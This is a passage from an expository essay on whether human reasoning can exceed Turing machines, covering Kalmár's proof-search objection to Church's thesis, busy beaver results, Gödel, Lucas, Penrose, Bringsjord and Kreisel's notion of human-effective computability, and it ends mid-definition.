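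If we give the clerk a fixed list of axioms and rules, step 2 becomes rote work. The clerk can write out all strings of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a proof that $M_n$ never stops. But then a Turing machine can carry out all of $K$. If the axioms are true, this machine never gives a wrong answer. Since no Turing machine computes $h$, it must fail to finish for some $n$.

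A clerk who may use "any correct argument" has no fixed rules to check an argument against. If a page of reasoning relies on a principle nobody has used before, the clerk has to judge whether the principle is true, and no instruction explains how. This takes insight, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's fourth condition on an effective method excludes. "Write 0 when you have a correct proof" is a short instruction, but so is "write 0 if $M_n$ never stops", and a clerk can't carry out either by rote. Line 6 also needs a person to find a proof whenever one exists, and the first instruction doesn't guarantee this because it sets no order in which to try all the possible arguments.

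Church had considered the possibility of new principles twenty years earlier, in a June 1937 letter to Józef Pepis that Sicard-Ramírez quotes. He wrote that finding an effectively calculable function that isn't recursive would mean discovering an "utterly new principle of logic", and that he would want to examine closely whether people could really apply it effectively. He was right to focus on how it would be applied. If a new axiom comes with rules for using it that a machine can check, adding it to the list only produces another list, and $K$ becomes another Turing machine. Kalmár's calculator needs an endless supply of new principles, and there must be no rule that generates them all.

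If $K$ isn't an effective method, Church's thesis doesn't imply that $K$ ever fails. Someone can accept the thesis and still believe that for every machine that never stops, there is a correct proof that it never stops. They only have to deny that a clerk could find all these proofs by following one list of rules. So the thesis doesn't have the consequence Kalmár found incredible.

Kalmár foresaw part of this reply. A defender might say that the thesis concerns only functions with a *uniform* method, whereas $K$ may need a new kind of proof for every machine. He answered that uniformity is relative. A schoolchild solves puzzles about ages and prices in different ways, and only later learns that linear equations solve both. Group theory has likewise unified methods that were once separate in algebra, number theory and geometry. He therefore wanted to leave uniformity out of the definition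 of calculability.

People often see only afterwards what two methods have in common, but once the pupil has learnt to solve linear equations, someone can write the method down and the pupil can apply it to the next puzzle. Nobody can write down now what all future proofs about machines will have in common. Also, if uniformity weren't required at all, every function would be calculable, because each input could have its own instruction. $K$ also requires the person to justify the answer, but they must work out how to do so themselves.

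### A notion that keeps growing

Kalmár saw no fault in a notion of calculability that nobody can write down in full. Boker and Dershowitz quote his view that some concepts "must remain pre-mathematical ones" because they keep changing as mathematics develops. Among these he included effective calculability, solvability, and provability by arbitrary correct means. An exact definition of any of them would eventually exclude something that belongs under the concept.

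At a congress in Moscow in 1956, Kalmár heard that the Soviet mathematician Pyotr Novikov had predicted that someone would eventually define correct proof as exactly as "recursive function" was supposed to define calculability. Kalmár thought this as implausible as Church's thesis. He agreed with Post that calling the thesis a definition obscures the need to keep testing it, but he rejected Post's talk of the limits of *Homo sapiens* because he didn't believe in absolute limits. He proposed that logicians say only that no *recursive* method solves a given family of problems, instead of calling the problems unsolvable.

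Kalmár's view seems much more convincing for proof than for calculation. Mathematicians adopt new axioms and sometimes disagree about whether to accept them. Ackermann did find a function that can be calculated by rule but that an exact definition had left out. But the recursive functions include it, and no rote method has yet led beyond them. Kalmár's example doesn't change this, since all its extra power comes from the search for proofs.

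### Is the consequence strange?

There might be unprovable truths about machines even if Church's thesis doesn't imply that there are. Kalmár knew that Gödel had proved something similar in 1931. For any consistent list of axioms that covers arithmetic and that people can check by rule, there is a machine that never stops but that the axioms don't prove never stops.

Kalmár didn't think this supported the idea of an absolutely unprovable truth, because Gödel's method also shows how to extend the axioms. We can add the axiom that the old ones are consistent, which anyone who trusts them should accept. This lets us prove the truth we couldn't prove before. The new list leaves another truth unproved, so we extend it again. Kalmár concluded that whoever sets up axioms for arithmetic takes on an obligation to keep extending them.

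The order of the quantifiers matters here too:

- For every acceptable list of axioms, there is a machine that never stops, although the list doesn't prove it.
- There is a machine that never stops, although no acceptable list of axioms proves it.

Gödel's work establishes the first statement. The second, Kalmár's supposed consequence, does not follow from the first, because each list may miss a different machine.

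We can easily make the second statement false by being generous about what is acceptable. If $M_p$ never stops on $p$, we can adopt "$M_p$ has not stopped by step $y$, for any $y$" as a new axiom. Kalmár added an axiom of this form to a system of arithmetic, and used Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that arithmetic is consistent to show that the result was consistent too. He didn't claim that this refuted the thesis. To know that the new axiom is safe, a person must first know that $M_p$ never stops on $p$, which is what they were trying to find out.

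So whether the second statement is true depends on which axioms people can recognise as correct. If a single mechanical list covers every argument that people could recognise as correct, the statement is true, whatever we think of Church's thesis. If there is no such list, it may be false. Gödel's theorem doesn't settle whether such a list exists, and Gödel thought the theorem left open whether any problem is absolutely unsolvable.

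An unprovable truth of this kind would perhaps not be so strange. If a machine stops, anyone can prove it by writing down the finitely many steps it took. There is no such record for a machine that runs for ever, so to prove that it never stops, people have to find a pattern that covers infinitely many steps at once. It would be more surprising, if anything, if every such machine had a pattern that people could find.

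### Busy beavers

Mathematicians have in effect been applying $K$ to small machines since the 1960s. In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced the *busy beaver* function. Here $BB(n)$ is the greatest number of steps that any machine with $n$ states and two symbols, a stroke and a blank, takes before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape and does eventually stop. In Radó's version, a machine moves one square left or right at every step, including the last. The winner with two states is:

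| State | Scanning a blank | Scanning a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| A | write a stroke, move right, go to B | leave it, move left, go to B |
| B | write a stroke, move left, go to A | leave it, move right and stop |

It stops after six steps and leaves four strokes on the tape. No two-state machine runs longer before stopping, so $BB(2) = 6$.

A clerk who could calculate $BB$ could also calculate $h$. For any $n$, the clerk can build a two-symbol machine that writes $n$ on a blank tape and then imitates $M_n$. If this machine has $s$ states and is still running after $BB(s)$ steps, it will never stop, so $h(n)$ is 0. The busy beaver function is therefore not recursive. Conversely, anyone for whom $K$ always works can find $BB(n)$ by applying the same two searches to each of the finitely many $n$-state machines.

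The known values, for one to five states, are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps in 1989, and a modern computer can run it in about a second. But it took another 35 years to show that no five-state machine runs for more steps before stopping. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine, and many of the machines never stop.

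An online group of mostly amateur researchers, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proof in 2024. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, they had to consider only 181,385,789 machines, because they filled in an entry of a table only when the machine first needed it. They ran the machines to find those that stop, and looked for separate proofs that the others never do. Some of these fall into a loop, or repeat a pattern further and further along the tape. For many more, a program found a class of situations that includes the starting position and that the machine can neither leave nor stop in. The general methods all failed on thirteen machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of these starts repeating only after more than $10^{51}$ steps. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument.

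This looks very much like what Kalmár's calculator does. The researchers ran machines and looked for proofs at the same time. They started without a complete list of methods and invented new ones for the machines that were left. Together, the two searches settled every machine.

But the result is not evidence against Church's thesis, because it concerns finitely many machines, and a Turing machine's table can hold any finite list of answers. The proofs also did not need an endless supply of new principles. Coq works from fixed rules, so a clerk with unlimited time could have found the same proofs by checking every possible proof in order, though the researchers needed ingenuity to find them within a lifetime.

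Any fixed set of rules will fail for some machine with enough states. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* describes a machine with 7,910 states that presumably runs for ever. The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can't prove that it does. People who trust certain stronger axioms can prove it, much as Kalmár would have expected. But they can't derive those axioms from the old rules, so they have to decide whether to believe them.

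Busy Beaver values become hard to determine long before 7,910 states. The value of $BB(6)$ was still unknown in 2025. In June of that year, researchers found that it is larger than a tower of powers of two, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, in which the number of twos is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

The size of the number is not the main difficulty. In 2024 members of the same group found a six-state machine that they called Antihydra. It generates a sequence that starts with 8, and gets each number from the one before by adding half of it, rounded down:

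$$8,\ 12,\ 18,\ 27,\ 40,\ 60,\ 90,\ 135,\ 202,\ 303,\ \ldots$$

Antihydra stops if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Of the ten numbers above, three are odd and seven are even. If odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often, like heads and tails with a fair coin, the machine will almost certainly never stop. But the sequence isn't random, and in 2025 nobody had a proof. A person who applies $K$ to Antihydra can keep extending the sequence and looking for an argument. If the machine never stops and no correct argument proves it, they will do both for ever and never have grounds for giving up.

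## A mathematician whose insight is not bound by rules

Kalmár's calculator needs an endless supply of new principles of proof, and Kalmár did not say where they would come from. Gödel suggested that they could come from mathematicians' understanding of their concepts, which he thought improves the longer they use them. He thought a mind that keeps improving in this way might calculate a function that no Turing machine computes. In 1972 he presented this as an objection to Turing's argument, which he had praised for decades.

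### A mind that keeps developing

Gödel's objection is the last of three short remarks, and he headed it "A philosophical error in Turing's work". Wilfrid Hodges (1998), in *Turing's philosophical error?*, adds that Gödel spent much of his career looking for gaps in Turing's argument. Chen (2022), in *Intuition and Ingenuity*, quotes the remark in full. Gödel took Turing to be trying to show that mental procedures can't go beyond mechanical ones, on the assumption that a person has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind. Gödel replied that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". He argued that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and come to understand new ones. At each stage they have finitely many states of mind, but the number may grow without limit while they carry out a single procedure.

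His example was set theory. The standard axioms guarantee an infinite set and let people build larger sets from it. Gödel was interested in stronger *axioms of infinity*, which guarantee sets too large to be obtained from the earlier axioms. He thought these stronger axioms only make explicit what the concept of a set already contains, rather than adding to it arbitrarily, so a mathematician who thinks hard enough about that concept could come to see that they are true.

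Such axioms can settle values of the halting function $h$ that the standard axioms cannot, much as stronger axioms prove that the 7,910-state machine never stops.

Gödel's mathematician could therefore look for $h(n)$ by Kalmár's two searches, using only the axioms accepted so far when searching for a proof. Every so often, the mathematician would reflect on the concept of a set until a stronger axiom became evident, add it to the list and continue searching.

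This reflection can produce every value of $h$ only if it never leads to a false axiom and, for every machine that never stops, eventually leads to an axiom strong enough to prove that the machine never stops. Gödel knew that he had only described what a counterexample to Church's thesis might look like, and he didn't claim that anyone could carry out such reflection. He wrote that nobody yet understood the process well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure. Mathematicians would have to understand their basic concepts much better, he wrote, before anyone could construct a procedure that really yielded a non-recursive function.

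### Why more states of mind are not enough

Suppose a clerk memorises all products up to 9 × 9 in the first year, up to 99 × 99 in the second, up to 999 × 999 in the third, and so on. The number of products the clerk knows grows without limit, and no finite table contains all of them. But the clerk calculates nothing that a Turing machine can't, because a short rule generates each year's table and a Turing machine can apply that rule.

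The logician Hao Wang, who recorded many conversations with Gödel, made the general point, quoted by Chen, that what matters is how the mind develops, not how many states it reaches. If the stages of its development "are related in a computable manner", a single machine that keeps modifying itself can match the mind at every stage. So Gödel needs a development that no Turing machine can reproduce but that is still systematic enough to count as a procedure. Examples are hard to think of, and the only candidate Gödel describes at any length is reflection on the concept of a set.

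Kleene called the idea "pie in the sky". He said an algorithm is a set of instructions that are fixed in advance and can all be communicated before the calculation starts. The instruction to reflect on the concept of a set can be stated in a sentence, but it doesn't specify which axiom to add.

Chen thinks that Kleene misunderstood Gödel, who never said that this procedure would be an algorithm. In a 1965 postscript, Gödel had distinguished mechanical procedures from finite procedures in general. He wrote that the existence of finite non-mechanical procedures "has nothing whatsoever to do with" whether Turing had defined mechanical procedures correctly.

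Gödel was sure that Turing had defined "mechanical" correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that the definition is "both correct and unique". He also needed it for his own work. Szabó cites a draft from the late 1930s in which Gödel explains why he couldn't state his incompleteness theorem in full generality in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, in which mechanical operations on formulas completely replace reasoning, and at the time nobody had an exact definition of a mechanical operation. With Turing's definition, Gödel could state the theorem in general without an account of everything that mathematicians can do by thinking.

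### Did Gödel misread Turing?

Chen reports two explanations of how Gödel could find an error in an argument whose conclusion he accepted. According to the logician Solomon Feferman, Gödel rejected the version of the argument that uses states of mind and accepted the one in which a note of instructions replaces them. According to Shagrir, he accepted the analysis of calculation but rejected the limits of the human mind as the reason calculation is finite. Chen finds it artificial to divide the argument this way, because Gödel's criticism doesn't single out one version and Turing presented the versions as variations on the same ideas.

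A simpler explanation is that Turing never claimed what Gödel says he did. Turing asked what processes a person can carry out in computing a number. He assumed that only finitely many states of mind need to be taken into account, which allows the person to have any number of others. In the same paper, he suggested that people might get further figures of a non-computable sequence by finding new methods. He could hardly have written that if he thought he had just shown that mental procedures never go beyond mechanical ones.

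The misreading is understandable, though, because Turing justified the finite number of states by saying that human memory is necessarily limited, and that is as true of a mathematician thinking about sets as of a clerk adding. If limited memory were the whole reason, the argument would apply to all thought. Gödel told Wang that the argument would be valid for all thought if one also assumed that there is no mind separate from matter and that the brain works basically like a digital computer. He thought the second assumption very likely. But he considered the first "a prejudice of our time", and expected science to refute it, perhaps by finding that the brain has too few nerve cells to do what the mind can be observed to do.

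Church's thesis doesn't depend on who is right about the mind and the brain. To follow a rule fixed in advance, a person uses only finitely many states of mind, whatever else they can think, and can write down anything more the work requires. Chen locates the real disagreement in this last point. Turing said that writing more symbols can take the place of more complicated states of mind, whereas Gödel doubted that symbols could replace an understanding of what an abstract term means. Gödel may have been right about mathematicians in general, but a clerk doesn't need to understand what a number is to add 47 and 36.

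### The disjunction of 1951

Gödel had once made a bolder claim. Sieg quotes him as inferring that a machine will never be able to replace the human mind, because no machine can decide which formulas of first-order logic are provable. Sieg calls this kind of formulation "overly dramatic". Gödel's conclusion doesn't follow, because people may be unable to decide every case either.

In his Gibbs lecture of 1951 he stated a more careful conclusion. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole numbers that it can never solve. He didn't exclude the possibility that both are true. His problems concerned equations with whole-number solutions, but one can run the same reasoning with the halting function:

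1. Let $P$ contain every number $n$ for which people could prove, by any reasoning that is evident to them, that $M_n$ never stops on input $n$. Assume that people who reason in this way make no mistakes, so every number in $P$ belongs to a machine that really never stops.
2. Either some Turing machine lists all the numbers in $P$ without ever listing the number of a machine that stops, or no Turing machine does.
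3. If no Turing machine does, then no reliable machine can match what people can prove.
4. If one does, its list must omit some $p$ for which $M_p$ never stops on $p$. Otherwise a clerk could find $h(n)$ by acting out $M_n$ while watching the list for $n$, and $h$ would be recursive. People can't prove that $M_p$ never stops, because then $p$ would be in $P$ and so on the list.

Kalmár found it incredible that there could be a truth nobody can prove, as in step 4. Gödel didn't believe it either, but he rejected the idea that the mind is a machine rather than Church's thesis. In a lecture of about 1938, he had said that people can always settle the number-theoretic questions a given formal system leaves open, by evident inferences from outside the system. Even if this is true of each system, it doesn't follow that people can settle every question, since another system may already contain all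 the inferences evident to them.

The assumption in step 1 is also a strong one. In a formal system of the usual kind, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. So if such a system represents human reasoning, even one contradiction would ruin the argument, and people are not reliable enough to avoid every contradiction. Charlesworth (2016) tries to make the argument depend less on this assumption.

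### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could show which half of the disjunction is true. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, begins by saying that Gödel's theorem seems to him to prove that minds can't be explained as machines. He adds that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts but was reluctant to commit himself. The argument goes roughly as follows:

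1. Suppose somebody says that a certain machine $T$ can do everything a human mind can do, including arithmetic.
2. $T$ works by fixed rules, so the arithmetical statements it can prove are the theorems of a formal system.
3. By Gödel's method, one can construct a formula $G$ which in effect says "This formula is unprovable in the system".
4. If the system is consistent, $G$ is unprovable in it, so $T$ can't prove $G$.
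5. But $G$ says that it is unprovable, so it is true, and a person can see this.
6. So a person can do something that $T$ can't do. The same goes for any other machine.

Lucas admitted in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that the reasoning in steps 3 to 5 "remains persistently unconvincing", because one feels that there must be a catch. He answered that Gödel had done all his work to show that there isn't one. In a later retrospective under the same title, Lucas (2003) explains why he didn't use Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to Turing machines. He preferred Gödel's theorem because it raises the question of truth as well as the question of what a machine can do.

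The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994, and proposed a mechanism in the brain that might let people see such truths. One of his versions uses machines that stop, so it connects directly with $h$:

1. Suppose that a Turing machine $A$ captures all the methods by which mathematicians can establish that a machine never stops. Started on $n$, it stops if those methods establish that $M_n$ never stops on $n$, and otherwise it runs for ever.
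2. $A$ is on the list of Turing machines. Say it is $M_a$.
3. If $M_a$ stopped on $a$, the methods would have established that $M_a$ never stops on $a$, which would be false. But the methods are sound, meaning that they never establish anything false. So $M_a$ never stops on $a$.
4. Since $A$ never stops on $a$, the methods captured by $A$ don't establish this fact.
5. Step 3 has just established it. So $A$ doesn't capture all of the mathematicians' methods after all.

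If this works, the mathematician knows that $h(a)$ is 0 and $A$ does not.

### What the mathematician would have to know

Lucas's argument requires the mathematician to know that the system is consistent, and Penrose's requires them to know that the methods are sound. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can conclude only that *if* the methods are sound, $M_a$ never stops on $a$. A machine can usually prove that conditional too, because the proof needs little more than ordinary arithmetic. The mathematician can do more than the machine only if they can also establish that the methods are sound.

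People have good reasons to believe that a familiar system such as ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But $A$ is supposed to capture everything that mathematicians could ever establish about machines that never stop. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that the program for $A$ might be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, in which case nobody could see that $A$ is consistent. Buechner (2020), in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, thinks this possibility undermines Penrose's argument because Penrose can't rule it out.

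An idealised mathematician has time to read any program, but reading it doesn't by itself show whether it is consistent. We can build another machine that searches through everything the program can prove and stops if it finds a contradiction. The program is consistent exactly when this machine never stops. So the mathematician can get the new value $h(a) = 0$ in this way only by first knowing another value of $h$ that may be just as hard to find.

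Lucas could say that he knows his own reasoning is sound, so any machine that captures it must be sound too. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) presents this as a dialogue, in which the other speaker asks whether he prints $G$. If he does, and $T$ describes everything he prints, then $T$ prints $G$ as well. But $G$ is the statement that $T$ never prints $G$, so he has said something false and his reasoning isn't sound. He can safely assert $G$ only if $T$ doesn't describe him, which is what he was trying to prove. The paper attempts a repair, in which the person prints only what they would assert under a stated assumption about $T$. But a machine can reason from an assumption too, so the repair still needs a conclusion that a person can draw from it and a machine can't.

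The argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that nobody can prove of a particular machine both that it captures all their methods of proof and that those methods are sound. A person could still be such a machine. In his Gibbs lecture, Gödel allowed that a finite rule might produce all the axioms that are evident to us. The mind would then be a machine that doesn't fully understand how it works, because we could recognise each axiom as true, one after another, but could never know with mathematical certainty that *everything* the rule produces is true.

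In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis objected that Lucas could verify the Gödel formula of every machine only if he could verify all the theorems of what Lewis called "Lucas arithmetic". Its rules of inference can require infinitely many premises, and it is doubtful that a finite being can use them. Lucas replied that he only had to answer whichever machine his opponent put forward, not verify everything at once. In 1979 Lewis argued that this doesn't help. That seems right, because the opponent can choose a machine whose consistency Lucas has no way to establish.

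Turing considered an argument of this kind in a report of 1948. He replied that it assumes the machine must never make mistakes, and that this "is not a requirement for intelligence". If people may trust methods they can't prove consistent, and may occasionally be wrong, the comparison is fair only if the machine may do the same. Buechner makes a related point, using a suggestion of Kreisel's. Gödel's theorem rules out certain proofs of consistency, but people might have other evidence that falls short of mathematical certainty, and a machine might be able to use such evidence too. Penrose wrote in 2016 that mathematicians have to *trust* the systems they use. Buechner answers that Penrose would then have to show that no machine can trust anything.

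So neither Lucas nor Penrose shows that the mind surpasses every machine. The replies to them don't show that the mind is a machine either, and Gödel's disjunction remains open.

### Judging whether a story is interesting

Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen also think that minds surpass Turing machines, but they don't rely on Penrose. The bookseller Powell's lists a chapter of their book *Superminds* under the title "A Refutation of Penrose's Gödelian Case". Their own argument against Church's thesis assumes that the set of all interesting stories is *productive* and that people can quickly and routinely decide which stories are interesting.

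A set of numbers is productive if a mechanical recipe can take any rule that lists only members of the set and produce a member that the rule misses. An example is the set of numbers of machines that never stop on their own number. Given a machine $M_e$ that stops only on such numbers, the recipe is to write down $e$, which works by the same reasoning as Penrose's argument. No Turing machine can decide which numbers belong to a productive set. The two premises therefore imply that Church's thesis is false if every story has a number and people decide by an effective method which stories are interesting.

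In the review *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, Smith (2007) quotes Bringsjord's reason for the premise about people, which is "simply the brute fact" that a normal, well-adjusted person can effectively decide whether a story is interesting. Bringsjord invites readers to try it themselves. Smith doubts that people can always decide, and asks how definite the idea of an interesting story is. His main objection is that "effective" is a technical term. Even if people reliably sort stories, it doesn't follow that they use a step-by-step algorithm, and they can't find out by introspection whether they use one.

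The premise about productive sets is at least as doubtful. To support it, someone would have to describe a recipe that turns any rule for listing interesting stories into an interesting story that isn't on the list. The endless variety of stories isn't enough, since decimal numerals are endlessly varied too, and a Turing machine can list them all. People's verdicts on stories don't help either, because anyone has judged only finitely many, and a Turing machine's table can hold any finite list of verdicts.

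The two premises together also prove far too much. By a theorem of the logician John Myhill, if the set of interesting stories is productive, there is a mechanical way to turn each number $n$ into a story that is interesting exactly when $M_n$ never stops on $n$. A reader with reliable taste could then find any value of the halting function:

1. Turn $n$ into its story.
2. Read the story.
3. If it is interesting, write 0. If it is dull, write 1.

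One of these stories would be interesting if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a reader could settle the conjecture by judging whether that story is interesting. Bringsjord and Zenzen might reply that the story could be extremely long, but then its readers would no longer be deciding quickly and routinely, and there would be no evidence that they could decide at all.

Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas make another claim, which Smith knows from a report by Darren Abramson. They say that people who understand from a picture that $1/2^n$ tends to 0 complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, like Zeus. Smith is incredulous, and a finite argument does seem to be enough to understand the limit without going through all the terms. Each term is half the one before, so however small a distance from 0 we choose, some term is smaller, and all the later terms are smaller still.

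### What success would leave untouched

If Penrose's argument worked, then for any machine $A$ that is supposed to capture human reasoning, the mathematician would know one value of $h$ that $A$ can't establish. It wouldn't follow that the mathematician knows *every* value of $h$. The mathematician could still have no idea whether most of the machines on the list ever stop.

Suppose that insight did supply every value. The mathematician would have to see that a system is consistent, or that an axiom is true of sets, without a rule for deciding it. An effective method can't include such a step. Anand, in *Is there a duality in the classical acceptance of non-constructive, foundational, concepts*, quotes Mendelson's definition, by which an algorithm "does not require ingenuity" and its application "is prescribed in advance". The mathematician's insight would therefore not affect Church's thesis,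 but it would show that people can find out more than they can calculate by rule.

Bringsjord saw that he needed a premise connecting the mind to the thesis. In a 1993 passage quoted by Anand, he argues that if minds aren't Turing machines, and there is overwhelming evidence that human thinking consists of effective processes, then Church's thesis is false. The conclusion follows, but the argument depends mostly on the second condition. "Effective" must mean the same here as it does in the thesis, and anyone who thinks that insight goes beyond Turing machines has little reason to believe that insight works by rote. Bringsjord's *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* still maintains that the thesis is false because minds compute more than Turing machines can, and calls the thesis "intrinsically cognitive". The thesis is about cognition only in the sense that it concerns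 what a person can do while following instructions.

People also make the opposite mistake and use Church's thesis to argue that the mind must be a computer. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, finds the most prominent arguments of this kind unsound. If the thesis is true, a Turing machine can do whatever a person does by rule. Whether people do *everything* by rule is a separate question, which psychologists and neuroscientists have to answer by studying people.

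*Problem Theory* (2014) does not separate the two questions. It argues that intuition would refute Turing's thesis if it solved a non-computable problem, because people could then effectively calculate what is not computable. The paper follows Post in treating the thesis as a law of nature about the limits of our species, and Casares likewise replaces "what is effectively calculable" with "what a person can calculate" in his proof. If "calculate" covers every way a person might reach an answer, a successful intuition would be a counterexample. But the thesis would then be stronger than Church's, because it would say that nothing people can do to find a function's values, by rote or otherwise, goes beyond Turing machines. Turing's analysis of a clerk does not support that stronger claim.

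### Is the thesis safe by stipulation?

The defence may look too easy, because whenever somebody imagines a person who obtains the values of $h$, the defender finds a condition that the person breaks. The condition about insight is the least precise of the four and seems able to exclude almost anything. If "insight" just meant "whatever a Turing machine can't do", Church's thesis would be true by definition and therefore empty, as Post feared.

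Logicians ruled out insight because they wanted a decision method for first-order logic that would replace ingenuity with routine, not because they wanted to exclude Gödel or Penrose. A method that relied on a mathematician's insight would have been no use to them. We can also apply this condition without knowing anything about Turing machines. A pupil who uses long multiplication to multiply 47 by 36 needs no insight, but the person who invented the method did, even though a Turing machine can multiply.

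Turing's note of instructions also suggests a practical test. The person writes down how to continue, and somebody with no talent for the subject follows the note. The person passes if the result is the same. A pupil halfway through a long multiplication would pass. Someone who has just seen that a new axiom of set theory is true would fail, because they can write down the axiom but have no instructions for finding the next one. Readers who judge stories by taste would also fail, unless they could write out their standards so exactly that any two clerks would always agree.

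Gödel's imagined procedure is the hardest case for this test. Suppose a school taught its students to reflect on the concept of a set, and the students, working separately, all arrived at the same new axiom each time. Suppose too that with these axioms they eventually settled every machine they were given, and nobody ever caught them in a mistake. Outsiders would have good evidence that the students were using a reliable method. If the students could explain it only to people who had the same training and had come to understand sets as they do, Church's thesis would survive, because the students would be relying on understanding rather than instructions. But the thesis would no longer be a reason to think people can't find the values of $h$.

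But if the students could write a finite list of instructions that led an untrained clerk to the same axioms by rote, the clerk would be calculating $h$ with pencil and paper. The condition about insight could not exclude this clerk, so Church's thesis would be false.

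## A community of mathematicians that never dies out

Mathematicians sometimes accept a new axiom, as they did with the axiom of choice in the early twentieth century. No one lives long enough to do this often, but a community might go on doing it forever. At any moment the community would know only finitely many axioms, and a Turing machine could list everything that follows from them. But over its whole history, the community might obtain every value of the halting function $h$.

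This case is harder to answer than the others because nobody in it does anything plainly superhuman. The community has no oracle and no infinite table, and it never completes infinitely many steps.

### Kreisel's two kinds of computability

Kreisel (1972), in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π11-paths*, distinguished two notions of computability. *Machine-effective* computability covers what Turing's clerk can compute. In *human-effective* computability, as Antonutti Marfori and Horsten quote him, "effective" means "humanly performable and not only mechanical". Roughly, a function $f$ is human-effectively computable if, for every numeral $m$, people can find a numeral $n$ and prove that $f(m) = n$. The proof may use any correct argument open to an idealised human mathematician. Logicians call provability in this sense *informal provability*. It isn't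 tied to one formal system, so a proof may use an axiom that nobody has thought of yet.

Rote calculation is a special case, because the clerk's working proves the value. Kalmár's search for proofs also belongs here. But Kalmár wanted to count his search as effective calculation, whereas Kreisel thought Turing had settled what rote calculation is and that human-effective computability needs its own version of Church's thesis. This version says that every human-effectively computable function is recursive. Kreisel believed that Turing had accepted it for the same reasons as the original, and that this was a mistake. (Gödel made a similar complaint, and it is doubtful that Turing held the view in either case.)

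Nobody has an exact definition of what people can prove. Kreisel thought one could still reason strictly about such a notion, and he called this *informal rigour*. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, point out that Kreisel never really defined the term, though he likened it to "philosophical proof". His best-known example concerns validity in first-order logic, where a formula is informally valid if it is true whatever its terms mean.

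1. Every formula with a formal proof is valid in this sense, because the axioms are valid and the rules lead only from valid formulas to valid formulas.
2. Every formula that is valid in this sense is true in all the structures that set theory describes.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every formula that is true in all those structures has a formal proof.

So even though nobody defined the informal notion, it applies to exactly the formulas that have formal proofs. Philosophers call this a *squeezing argument* because the informal notion lies between two exact ones that coincide.

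A squeezing argument for informal provability would need both a lower and an upper bound. People can prove at least what follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Antonutti Marfori and Horsten know of no convincing argument for a sharp upper bound. Turing's analysis, which Kreisel also counted as a success, worked by finding the right idealisation of a person who calculates, not by squeezing. Kreisel expected the right idealisation to be harder to find for human-effective computability, and difficult to apply once found, because it would be "far removed from our ordinary experience".

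### What the community is like

Antonutti Marfori and Horsten propose their own idealisation, in which the calculator is the human mathematical community as a whole. They explicitly exclude anything that only God or an oracle could prove. Time passes in separate steps and has no last moment. At each moment the community knows finitely many axioms, but there is no limit to how many it will eventually know. A general pattern such as the principle of induction counts as one axiom. The community never forgets or makes mistakes, and it always knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

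No real group could have drawn infinitely many conclusions by a given date. The two authors say that assuming otherwise only simplifies the picture, since the community would draw each conclusion sooner or later. The assumption does no harm in a comparison with Turing machines, which can list the same conclusions. The authors are stricter about the number of axioms, because a community with infinitely many unrelated axioms at one time would differ from real mathematicians in kind, not just in degree.

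Freedom from error is a much bigger assumption here than it was for the clerk. The clerk's instructions determine which digit is correct, but no instructions determine which axiom the community should accept next. Gottlob Frege was careful, yet he took one of his axioms for a law of logic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that it led to a contradiction. A community that accepts new axioms for ever and is never wrong has reliable judgement without a rule to guide it, and this is probably what makes the community superhuman, if anything does.

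### A language for what people can know

In 1985 Stewart Shapiro published a formal system called *Epistemic Arithmetic*, or EA, which makes it possible to state exactly what the community can do. It adds one symbol, □, to the language of arithmetic. □$A$ means "it can be known a priori that $A$", where "a priori" means by reasoning alone, so measuring a constant of nature doesn't count. EA has the Peano axioms and four principles about □, which Horsten (1998), in *In Defense of Epistemic Arithmetic*, sets out with the letter K in place of the box:

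1. If $A$ can be known, then $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ can be known, then it can be known that $A$ can be known.
3. If $A$ can be known, and "if $A$ then $B$" can be known, then $B$ can be known.
4. Whatever EA proves can be known.

We can't read □ as "provable from the Peano axioms". By Principles 1 and 4, it can be known that if 0 = 1 can be known, then 0 = 1. If □ had that meaning, the Peano axioms would prove their own consistency, which Gödel showed they can't do. *T-BAT semantics and its logics* (2025) similarly contrasts formal and informal provability. Informal provability obeys a principle that the exact logic of formal provability lacks, and philosophers still disagree about whether every informal proof is just an incomplete sketch of a formal one.

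The position of □ changes what a sentence means. Let $\eta(n,y)$ be the formula for "$y$ is the value of $h(n)$". Then □∃$y$ $\eta(n,y)$ means it can be known that $h(n)$ has *some* value, which is trivial because every machine either stops or doesn't. But ∃$y$ □$\eta(n,y)$ means that some particular number can be known to be the value, which requires settling whether $M_n$ stops.

Two versions of Church's thesis for the community differ by a single box. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ be any formula that defines a function. *Epistemic Church's Thesis*, or ECT, is Shapiro's version:

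$$\Box\,\forall x\,\exists y\,\Box\,\varphi(x,y) \;\rightarrow\; \text{some Turing machine computes the function that } \varphi \text{ defines.}$$

ECT⁺, which the logician John Myhill proposed, drops the first box:

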